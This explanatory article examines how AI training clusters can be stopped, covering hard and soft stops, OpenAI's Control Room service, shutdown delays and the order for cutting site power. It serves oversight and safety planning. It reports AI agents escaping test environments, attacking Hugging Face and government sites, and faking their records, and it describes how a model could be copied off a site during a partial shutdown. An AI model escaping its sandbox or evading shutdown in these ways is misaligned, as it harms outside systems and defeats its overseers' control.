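# Physical stop mechanisms at large AI training sites: who should hold them, and why they are kept off the network

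## What a large training cluster is and what keeps it running

A physical stop is a device that a person at the site uses to end an AI training run by hand, and that no network command can operate or override. A main breaker can serve as one if nobody can close it again remotely. The stop interrupts a training cluster, which consists of thousands of AI chips at one or more sites, linked to train one model together. Interest in such stops grew during 2026, when members of the US Congress from both parties introduced bills that would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems, as USA Today reported in September. People still disagree about whether the stop of last resort should be out of reach of every network, and about who should hold it, particularly whether the holders should answer to the state where the cluster is located.

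If a training run has to end within ten minutes, an engineer at the developer, perhaps in another country, can cancel the job from a laptop. An administrator can switch off the servers through the separate network used for repairs, and a technician in the electrical room can open the breakers. These people act on different equipment, leave different things running, and may work for different employers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a single building could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or cutting the power. He was less sure that the company responsible would ever do it, and he thought giving the task to government staff would raise more difficulties than giving it to the operator. His first point is sound for one building, but how far it applies to a whole cluster depends on what the cluster consists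 of.

### The layers, from the training job to the grid

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: the computing machines, the storage, an access zone where users and outside data enter, and a management zone where administrators configure the rest. It leaves the building and the controls for power and cooling to a separate effort. Anyone who wants to stop a training run needs a finer division that also includes those controls, because interrupting one layer usually leaves the layers beneath it working.

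A training job is a program that runs on all the cluster's chips at once and advances in steps. In each step, every group of chips processes its share of a batch of data and computes gradients, the corrections that would reduce the model's errors on that data. The groups then exchange gradients, use the sum to update the model's parameters and begin the next step. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the average step at about 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of roughly 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). In the usual, synchronous form of training, all the chips wait for one another, so a single faulty GPU may force the whole job to restart.

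The layer below the job is the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, starts them and ends them. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, which is common in clusters modelled on scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which operators increasingly use in virtualised environments. Cancelling a job through the scheduler ends it in an orderly way, but the machines stay on, and anyone with the same access can restart the job.

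*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3, in which each server held eight GPUs and two ordinary processors. Servers of this kind also have a baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. Through it, an administrator elsewhere can monitor temperatures, install firmware and switch the server off and on. These controllers connect to the management zone over a separate management network, which stays usable when the operating system has hung. This network can therefore be used to switch thousands of servers off quickly, and to switch them back on just as quickly. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in the controllers, including insecure interfaces that allow full remote access.

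The links between chips form a separate layer of the cluster. Short, very fast connections join the GPUs inside a server, and a high-speed network joins the servers. Meta's 2024 cluster had 16 GPUs to a rack, 192 racks to a pod and eight pods in one building, or about 24,000 GPUs, of which the Llama 3 run used up to 16,000. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, according to Salpekar and colleagues, and in their network a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Links can also join distant sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres at different locations with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model nearly in real time. Cutting these links leaves every chip powered but prevents the exchange of gradients across the cut. How much of the model each side still holds depends on how the developer has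 divided the work. In Meta's newer design, each building can hold at least one complete copy.

Storage holds the training data and the saved states of the model. Llama 3 used 240 petabytes of storage across 7,500 servers. If a training job loses its storage, it can keep running only until it needs more data or has to save.

A training cluster needs constant cooling because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Chips slow down automatically when they get too warm, and shut off to avoid damage if they keep heating up. Temperature affects speed even in normal operation. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day because of higher midday temperatures. A loss of cooling would therefore end a run, but its timing would be less predictable than with a loss of power, and the risk to the equipment would be greater.

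Electricity flows from the grid connection to the racks through transformers, switchgear (the breakers and switches that route or interrupt it) and further distribution equipment. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a short time, and generators, where a site has them, take over if the failure lasts. Disconnecting only the grid may therefore leave the servers running.

Some sites use generators for regular supply as well as backup. Colossus 2, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (then xAI), needed more power than the local grid could supply. According to 24.kg's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*, a news report from January 2026, seven 35-megawatt (MW) gas turbines supported the site at the time, and large battery units smoothed the peaks in demand. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* describes the turbines at Musk's sites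 as a temporary supply until the grid connection is complete. If a utility opened its breaker to such a site, it would cut off only one of several power sources.

### Checkpoints and why runs survive interruptions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, from which the run can resume. It contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters) and a record of how far the run has read through its data. In the system Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs write a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, the developer would lose at most about 33 minutes of work if the whole cluster stopped without warning, not counting the time needed to restart or any damage to equipment.

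Developers save this often because large clusters break down frequently. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama 3 run. Forty-seven were planned, for firmware upgrades or configuration changes, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the other interruptions.

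Those figures are from 2024, and the engineering has since improved at moderate scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports, secondhand, that ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept 9,600 GPUs in effective training 97% of the time over three months. Larger clusters are harder to keep running. Salpekar and colleagues report that at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes and a full synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

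One remedy for GPU failures also matters for how a stop would work. It divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. All the GPUs in a replica are in the same building, but different replicas can be in different buildings. When a GPU fails, only its replica drops out, and the others go on training. The lost replica restarts with replacement hardware, copies the current state from a healthy replica, and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which it has caught up. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80%.

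If a GPU does not respond within 60 seconds, the software counts it as lost. A GPU whose power somebody has cut on purpose will time out in the same way. A technician who cuts power to one building of several may therefore slow the run without ending it, and the software may bring the missing part back as soon as it finds working machines. Not every developer automates restarts so thoroughly. For the Salamandra language models, somebody had to submit a new job by hand after each error, although the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) adds that a simple setting in Slurm can reduce the need for this. Whether a stopped run stays stopped thus depends partly on how the software is configured, and a lasting stop must either reach every part of the cluster or disable the software that restarts the run.

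Checkpoints make a stop less disruptive, since even an abrupt cut (a hard stop) loses perhaps half an hour of the developer's progress rather than months. They also limit what a stop achieves, because the model survives in storage and a developer with another cluster and access to the checkpoint could resume training there.

### The size of current sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Anthropic and Amazon share at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The 16,000 GPUs in the Llama 3 run came to about 11 MW at 700 watts each, not counting the rest of the servers.

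The research organisation Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures give the power capacity of the computing hardware alone, not its consumption. For large operators such as Amazon, Epoch AI by default multiplies this capacity by about 1.2 to estimate the whole facility's peak demand, which would bring New Carlisle to some 1,240 MW. Companies' own claims can be higher than Epoch AI's estimates. Musk announced a gigawatt (1,000 MW) at Colossus 2 in January, ten months before Epoch AI's lower figure.

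Colossus 2 leads when sites are ranked by computing capacity rather than power. It has the equivalent of about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), which cites Epoch AI's data. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

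Power use on this scale also affects the grid. When all the GPUs in the Llama 3 run paused or shut down together, the data centre's demand could swing by tens of megawatts at once, which the Llama 3 team described as stretching the limits of the grid. A sudden stop at one of today's largest sites could remove a far larger load, so the utility has an interest in how the site shuts down.

A site also differs from a cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if no network joins them. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km apart. Such a site can run many jobs for several customers, and a single training run can also span several sites. Cutting power to a whole site may therefore stop unrelated work there and still miss part of the run.

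### Who owns, runs and supplies a cluster

The developer is the company that trains the model. Its engineers control the training job and usually decide when to save, pause or restart it. The site operator runs the facility, including the power and cooling and sometimes the servers and the scheduler. A landlord may own the land and the building without operating the machines, and the electricity utility controls its side of the grid connection.

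One company can fill several of these roles, or each can belong to a different company. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the older Memphis cluster, and its competitor Anthropic as the user. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Quartz (2026). Outsiders often cannot tell who is behind a site. In PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not tell them who uses it or how much. The parties also have reasons to distrust one another. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in shared facilities, where users want privacy for their data, model owners want protection for their models, and operators want protection from whatever the other two bring in.

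The host state is where the cluster stands, and its law binds the people in the electrical room. The home state is where the company that owns or uses the cluster is based, and it can reach the executives and engineers who control the training job. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, which is both host and home state for an American company training there. When a company trains abroad, the two states differ, and an order from one government may have to be carried out by staff who answer to the other.

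The holder of a stop is the person or people who can make it happen. For example, an official might have the authority to order a stop while a technician employed by the site operator has the key to the switch room, so neither can stop the run alone.

### An ability to stop and a decision to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. The two are easily confused because proposals for stop mechanisms often come from people who also want AI development to pause or end. Barnett and Scher, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit which holds that advanced AI could cause human extinction, favour both. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide, should governments decide to. A "Halt" is the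 decision itself, a global moratorium that might last decades. They argue that building the Off Switch "does not entail shutting down immediately" and does not require agreement about how great the danger is.

In practice, the ability to stop a training run is separate from a policy of halting AI. Meta deliberately interrupted its Llama 3 run, and nobody would call that a policy of halting AI. A government that wants AI development to go as fast as possible could still want the means to end a run that is attacking outside computers. The two are harder to separate politically, because an ability that exists is easier to use, for bad purposes as well as good ones. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce.

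A physical stop at one site does much less than the Off Switch that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. It stops whatever is running there but doesn't affect copies of a model elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centres, but they are unsure that a shutdown is technically possible for a system that has spread widely across personal computers.

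## Hard stops and soft stops

A hard stop cuts power or connections immediately, without waiting for the software to finish or save anything. A soft stop tells the software to halt in an orderly way, usually after saving its state, while the equipment stays powered. Opening the main breaker is a hard stop, and cancelling the job through the scheduler is a soft stop. The terms describe how the run ends, regardless of who ends it or from where. If an administrator in another country switches off the servers through the management network, that is a hard stop, while a technician inside the building who types a command to halt the job is making a soft stop.

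### Stop categories for machinery

Designers of factory machines have long had the same choice, because a robot arm can either lose power in mid-movement or brake first. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, which are quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. Category 0 immediately removes power from the actuators, the motors and other parts that make the machine move. Categories 1 and 2 are controlled stops, which Schneider Electric defines as stops in which the actuators have power throughout the stopping process. Category 1 removes the power once the machine has stopped, while category 2 leaves it on.

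Each category has an equivalent on a training cluster:

| Category | Equivalent on a cluster | Type of stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody opens the breakers, or switches off every server, while the job is running | Hard | The last checkpoint in storage |
| 1 | The job saves a checkpoint and ends, and then the power goes off | Soft, then hard | A fresh checkpoint in storage |
| 2 | The scheduler cancels or pauses the job, and the chips stay on | Soft | A checkpoint and a working cluster |

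The standard covers machines, which injure people by moving, so an engineer can remove the hazard by cutting power to the motors and can leave the control electronics on. In a cluster, the part to stop depends on the hazard. If the worry is that a model in training is becoming too capable, the chips are the part to stop. If AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision) are breaking into outside computers, cutting the network connection is at least as important as stopping the chips.

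Under the machinery rules, only stop categories 0 and 1 may be used for an emergency shutdown, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor. Category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. This is probably because a motor that still has power can start moving again if the controller has a fault. Chips that stay powered after a soft stop can likewise start computing again, so by this rule a soft stop alone would not qualify as an emergency stop for a cluster.

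Category 1 seems to combine the advantages of both, but only if the power goes off regardless of what the software does. When a robot run by the IRC5 controller stops this way, its motors brake it and the drives lose power after about one second, according to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled phase of such a stop as "not safety-relevant". The protection comes from the final power cut, and the braking only makes the stop gentler. A cluster could work the same way, with a timer that opens the breakers after, say, five minutes whether or not the checkpoint is complete. If the timer instead waited for a signal that the job had finished saving, a job that hung, or a model that interfered with the signal, could postpone the cut indefinitely. Even with a fixed timer, whatever prompted the stop can continue for those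 five minutes. That may be tolerable if a run has exceeded its permitted size, but much less so if an attack is in progress.

The popular term "kill switch" covers both hard and soft stops. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that would be a soft stop on a cluster, because it works entirely through software and leaves the chips powered. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the term makes stopping sound like a matter of engineering a reliable switch, when the harder task is to settle who may stop a system and on what evidence.

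### How hard and soft stops compare

A breaker interrupts the current less than a second after someone operates it. An orderly stop takes longer because the job has to finish its current step and then write a checkpoint. A step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs. These times don't include how long people need to decide or to reach the breaker.

Which stop is more complete depends on whether the aim is to stop a set of machines or a particular job. Cutting the power ends everything on the equipment behind the breaker, including other customers' work and any program nobody knew was there, but it does not affect the next building. A command to the scheduler can end one job in every building it occupies and leave the rest of the site running, but it misses any process the scheduler did not start. The breaker is therefore more useful against an unauthorised program on unknown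 machines, while the scheduler may work better for a known job spread across four buildings.

Hard stops also take more work to undo. According to *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine *Control Design*, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the machine's initial state. The equivalent on a cluster is to restore the power, boot thousands of servers, check them for faults and load the last checkpoint. Undoing a soft stop may take one command, which is convenient after a false alarm but also makes it easy for an intruder, or an employee with a deadline who thinks the alarm was false, to restart training.

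A stop mechanism can fail, and engineers can choose in advance what happens when it does. According to Control Design, the US machinery standard NFPA 79 requires non-retentive relays for category 0 stops. Such a relay holds its contacts closed only while its coil has current, so a broken wire in that circuit stops the machine instead of leaving it running with a stop button that doesn't work. Engineers call this failing safe. A data centre could adopt the same principle, but a loose wire might then shut down a billion-dollar cluster.

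A soft stop has more ways to fail, because the command has to arrive, the software has to act on it, and all the hardware and firmware below the software has to work. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made this point at a conference in September 2025. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he said that much safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug on it. He proposed building real-time kill switches into the hardware of AI clusters to make sure that pulling the plug stayed possible. These would be closer to a hard stop than anything OpenAI has since announced.

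### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public account of a soft stop at a leading developer is of Control Room, a central service that OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. It did so after a series of incidents in which its agents broke out of test environments and, according to The Indian Express, probed or hacked outside platforms, including the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in several countries.

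Control Room connects two things that already existed. One is the workload, meaning the job that a researcher runs, such as an evaluation or a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The other is the inference engine, which runs the model on GPUs and produces its output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the sequence:

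1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code registers with Control Room. The registration links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine.
4. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. If it does, the engine produces the output.
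5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system instructs Control Room to mark the identifier as stopped. At the next check Control Room refuses permission, and the engine produces nothing.

The job's own code never receives a command to halt. It keeps running and can keep sending requests, which the engine refuses. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that the stop therefore does not depend on the workload carrying out a command. This improves on cancelling a job through its own code, which a researcher may have written carelessly or an agent may have altered. Control Room is also an unusual soft stop because the workload receives no signal to save its state.

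According to OpenAI, a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction to stop it. The delay occurs because the system handles too many requests to look up every permission afresh, so it caches permissions and may briefly keep using one after the order to stop. OpenAI intends to reduce the delay to zero. Until then, a job may continue to produce output for about half a minute, which is short compared with the time people take to decide but long enough for software to send many requests.

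If Control Room goes down, whether through a fault or an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. Like the non-retentive relay, it fails safe, so an attacker gains nothing by simply disabling it. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt all the research that depends on it. In December 2024, an internal change meant to collect more monitoring data across OpenAI's fleet degraded or disabled all of its services for over four hours, according to the company's write-up. An equivalent fault in Control Room would have made the engines refuse every research job, dangerous or not. Refusing requests during an outage also doesn't protect against an intruder who leaves Control Room running and makes it approve every request.

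Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. The systems that serve customers have their own shutdown tools, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*. Within research, whether Control Room can stop a job depends on how the job uses the model. Reinforcement learning constantly needs new output from the model, so refusing that output stalls the training. Pretraining, the earlier and often larger stage in which a model learns to predict stored text, uses no output from an inference engine. A check on output would not interrupt it, so the operator would have to stop the job through the scheduler or cut the power.

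After a Control Room stop, the GPUs still have power, the network is up, other jobs continue, and the workload's code can still do anything that needs no further output from the model. For example, the stop does not end a program that an agent has already written and started. In the machinery standard's terms, this is a category 2 stop, which designers may not use for emergencies. OpenAI describes Control Room as one part of a wider approach that includes monitoring and measures against security breaches.

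### The delay before the order

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives an instruction. Before that, a person or monitoring system has to detect a problem and decide to act. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The two periods can total an hour, about a hundred times as long as Control Room's 35-second delay.

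The rule sensibly requires responders who are still unsure after half an hour to pause, without first having to prove danger. But the pause still depends on people following the rule. In a letter to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, OpenAI said it wants to automate more of this. Its engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' account of the letter in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar (2026), in his reply, gives 31 August. The Next Web added that the process still relied on people at the time. Control Room has since partly changed that, because the monitoring system can now send it a stop order directly, depending on how severe the problem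 is.

OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that decisions have caused more delay than machinery. A security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Casar's letter mentions another alert on 5 July, after which the evaluations also continued. Some 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face. Even an instant kill switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who could have used it had looked at the evidence and chosen not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a 30-minute verification window would have left plenty of time to stop the agents,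 provided that the responders decided to do so.

In September, the decision to stop a training run and the mechanism for stopping it both failed. A research model found a gap in the internet restrictions of its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV, OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Having an automatic stop may have made matters worse, because the reviewer could have taken the run's continuing as a sign that it was meant to continue.

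An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows that a faster response is possible. On 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers by an OpenAI model under test. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines by cutting their connections, and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. The case is only loosely comparable with the September run, because the institute was shutting down its own tests and had no expensive training run to lose.

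Emergency stops on machinery avoid most of this delay because they require no verification. According to the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen, one person triggers the stop by hand and has to understand the device instantly, without consulting instructions. Even then, people may not press it quickly. Perez describes a man who was trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. The hazard was visible and nobody needed permission to act, whereas the responders at OpenAI had to interpret the logs of agents that, according to Casar, had faked some of their records.

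### What an abrupt stop costs

Responders may hesitate because they expect a stop to be expensive, especially an abrupt one. Suppose, for illustration, that a cluster has 100,000 chips that each cost $3 an hour, and the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. The cluster then costs $300,000 an hour. An abrupt stop is equally likely to fall at any moment between checkpoints, so it loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth $75,000, and at most 30 minutes, worth $150,000. An orderly stop that saves a checkpoint first loses almost no work.

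Both kinds of stop leave the chips idle until the run resumes. If P is the hourly cost of the cluster, T the time between checkpoints and D the duration of the stop, an abrupt stop costs P × (T/2 + D) on average and an orderly one P × D. The two differ by a fixed $75,000, while the cost of idleness grows with every hour:

| Duration of the stop | Cost of idle chips | Average work lost in an abrupt stop | Lost work as a share of the total |
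|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $75,000 | $75,000 | 50% |
| 1 hour | $300,000 | $75,000 | 20% |
| 1 day | $7.2 million | $75,000 | 1% |
| 2 weeks | $100.8 million | $75,000 | less than 0.1% |

For any stop longer than 15 minutes, the downtime costs more than the abruptness. Restarting adds the same amount to hard and soft stops, about $50,000 if it takes the ten minutes that Meta's engineers report for a full restart at this scale. These estimates exclude equipment damage and effects on the grid, which are the more serious objections to cutting power suddenly. But a developer whose cluster already has a hardware failure every 18 minutes has little reason to fear the computation lost to one more interruption.

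The cost of stopping first and checking afterwards can be estimated from the same figures. If OpenAI's responders paused a run of this size immediately and then took their 30 minutes to verify the alarm, each false alarm would cost $150,000 in idle chips, or $225,000 on average if the pause were abrupt. Ten false alarms a week would cost $1.5 million to $2.3 million, or 3 to 4.5% of the cluster's weekly cost of $50.4 million. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. False alarms could be much more frequent than ten a week, which would make stopping first impractical for a whole cluster. It would still be affordable for small jobs, which make up much of what a laboratory runs.

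The table assumes that stopped chips sit idle, but after a soft stop they may be given other work. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra, its most advanced model at the time, into more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. If a developer could reassign 85% of the chips in the table's example, an hour's stop would waste $45,000 rather than $300,000. One week at one company is thin evidence, and it does not show whether the substitute work was as valuable. But it suggests that a soft stop saves money mainly by leaving the chips available for other work, and much less by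 preserving 15 minutes of work. A government that ordered a soft stop to reduce total AI development would achieve little, because the computing would mostly move to other models.

### Cutting only the network, and pausing a job

Two cases don't fit the definitions neatly. In the first, somebody disconnects the network cables and leaves the power on. This is a hard stop, because it cuts the connections at once and gives the software no chance to save. The machinery categories include controlled stops with and without power afterwards, but their only uncontrolled stop cuts the power, so they don't cover this case.

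The effect of a network cut depends on which connections are cut. Cutting the site's link to the outside prevents agents in the cluster from reaching other computers and outsiders from sending commands to it. This may contain a run without ending it, because a training job with its data and storage on site can continue without the link. Cutting the links between the chips halts synchronous training, but each server still works and may still have a connection to the outside. If the cut falls between buildings that each hold a complete copy of the model, one of them may carry on alone. "Hard" therefore describes the method and does not guarantee that the run ends, so an order to make a hard stop would have to specify which connections to cut.

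The second case is a paused job whose chips stay powered. This is a soft stop, even if the job does not save a checkpoint first, because software halts the job and nobody removes power or connections. Whether a pause is enough depends on the reason for it. If a regulator wants a run to stay below some limit on its size, a pause is enough for as long as it lasts. A pause is weaker during an attack, because programs the agents have already started may keep running on the same machines or elsewhere. Perez points out more generally that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running in another.

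A pause also leaves the model's parameters in the memory of working chips, ready for the run to continue. From outside the building, it is hard to tell whether a cluster has paused for good or will resume at midnight. The developer's assurance does not settle the question, and neither does a lower power reading, since other jobs may be using the chips. To be certain that the run cannot resume, someone must either control every route by which the command to resume could arrive or switch off the power.

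## Cutting the power at the site

Switching off the power at a large site and keeping it off requires several actions in different rooms, because engineers design data centres to keep computers running when any one power source fails.

### Why opening the grid connection is not enough

Opening only the breakers at the grid connection usually leaves the chips running, because an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the servers takes over at once. NERC's *Incident Review*, a January 2025 report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the US grid, describes three designs:

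- A central UPS typically supplies 2 to 5 MW of equipment from a bank of batteries. The batteries last long enough for a backup generator to start.
- Small UPS units in the racks do the same job for 3 to 4 kilowatts (kW) each.
- A rotary UPS draws on a spinning flywheel while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

Where somebody has to cut the power depends on the design of the backup power system. With a central UPS, opening the breaker between the UPS and the servers ends the supply immediately. If the batteries are in the racks, opening the same breaker only starts them discharging, and the chips run until the batteries are empty or somebody switches off each unit. With a rotary UPS, opening the grid breaker starts the engine, which can run for as long as it has fuel.

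After a fault on a transmission line on 10 July 2024, demand from data centres in northern Virginia fell by about 1,500 MW, and some 1,260 MW of it did not return to the grid for hours. The utility had not disconnected any of this load. The owners told NERC that the data centres' own controls had switched it to backup power. If a utility opened its breaker to stop a training run, it would probably see a similar sudden fall in demand while the computers kept running.

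Some developers may leave training chips without backup generators, since checkpoints limit the work lost in an outage. Disconnecting such a site from the grid would end the run once the batteries ran out. Whoever holds the stop therefore needs the site's electrical drawings, and somebody to update them whenever the site adds a hall or a turbine.

### Why the order matters

Perez uses the process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, as his model of a sequenced shutdown, in which operators have to stop things in a particular order. For example, if operators cut all the electricity to a reactor whose contents give off heat, they stop the cooling pumps and the stirrer while the reaction continues. Temperature and pressure can then rise until the vessel vents or bursts, causing the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

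Chips are safer in this respect because they stop producing heat as soon as they lose power. But shutting down a cluster in the wrong order could allow the model to be copied off the site. Suppose a technician cuts the power to one building of four and leaves the outside network connections open. Software in the other three buildings can detect the loss within a minute, and so could an AI agent running there. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, a complete copy could leave the site in about 65 seconds.

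Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system can get around an attempt to interrupt it. Today's models may or may not try to copy themselves out during a power cut, but an intruder who controlled part of the cluster might well try to copy them. Closing the external links before cutting the power is an easy precaution against both.

A workable order for a physical shutdown is:

1. **Save, if time allows.** The staff tell the job to write a checkpoint and give it a fixed time, say five minutes. If an attack is in progress, they skip this step.
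2. **Isolate the external links.** They unplug the fibres that connect the cluster to the internet, to the developer's offices and to other sites in the same run. They also unplug the management network's outside connection. If the checkpoint goes to storage at another site, the save has to finish first.
3. **Block the generators that can feed the chips.** They set the controls so that the engines cannot start automatically, and shut down any turbines that supply the chips in normal operation. Otherwise a second supply could take over if the grid failed or somebody opened the main breaker.
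4. **Open the breakers feeding the chips.** These have to be on the chips' side of the UPS. If the racks contain batteries, the staff switch those off too.
5. **Keep cooling and safety systems running.** This applies throughout. Storage, network equipment and neighbouring halls still need cooling, and people in the building need lighting, fire detection and working doors. Cameras and access logs are also useful for the investigation afterwards.
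6. **Lock the breakers open.** A padlock through the mechanism prevents anyone from closing the breaker, whether by hand or with a motor that takes commands from a network.

The lock matters most for a lasting stop. Large breakers often have motors so that staff can operate them from a control room, and without a lock, an intruder who reached the controls could close the breakers again and restore power. Electricians already know how to lock out equipment because US workplace-safety rules require them to do it before repairs. Switching high-power equipment can cause explosive electrical arcs, so a trained electrician should operate the breaker, even if an official gives the order.

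Step 3 is harder at a site that generates its own electricity. Once the chips stop drawing power, the turbines' output can only go to the grid, and the site may not have permission to export it. Without it, the controls have to shut the turbines down in time. Grid companies have reason to test this before a site opens, and an operator planning a physical stop could use the same test.

### Acting at the rack, the hall or the whole site

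The staff can cut the power close to the chips, at the grid connection or somewhere in between. Cutting it close to the chips is more selective but takes longer. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill 6,250 racks like those that Meta used for Llama 3, which hold 16 GPUs each. If switching off a rack takes 30 seconds, one technician would need 52 hours, and a team of 20 would need more than two and a half. Newer racks hold more chips, so there are fewer racks to switch off, but probably still too many for people to stop a whole cluster quickly rack by rack.

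The GPUs in this example draw 700 watts each, or 70 MW in total, not counting the rest of the servers. If each central UPS supplies 2 to 5 MW, the GPUs need 14 to 35 of them. A few people could open that many breakers within minutes, or a single hard-wired circuit could trip them all at once.

| Level | What the staff operate | Time for 100,000 GPUs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 6,250 rack switches | Hours, even with a large team | Too slow for a whole cluster |
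| Hall | 14 to 35 or more breakers behind the UPS units | Minutes, or seconds with a common circuit | Misses batteries in the racks and halls elsewhere |
| Site | The main breakers, plus all batteries and generators | Seconds for the grid supply, longer for the rest | Also cuts cooling, safety systems and other customers |

Cutting power at the rack makes sense for a small job or a single server that behaves suspiciously. For a whole training run, cutting power to the hall is usually better. This removes power from the chips directly, doesn't affect the building's other systems, and works whatever happens to the grid. However, stopping a run that occupies several buildings requires a person or a hard-wired circuit in each. Cutting off the whole site is a last resort for when nobody knows where on the site the program is running.

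### Emergency power-off buttons

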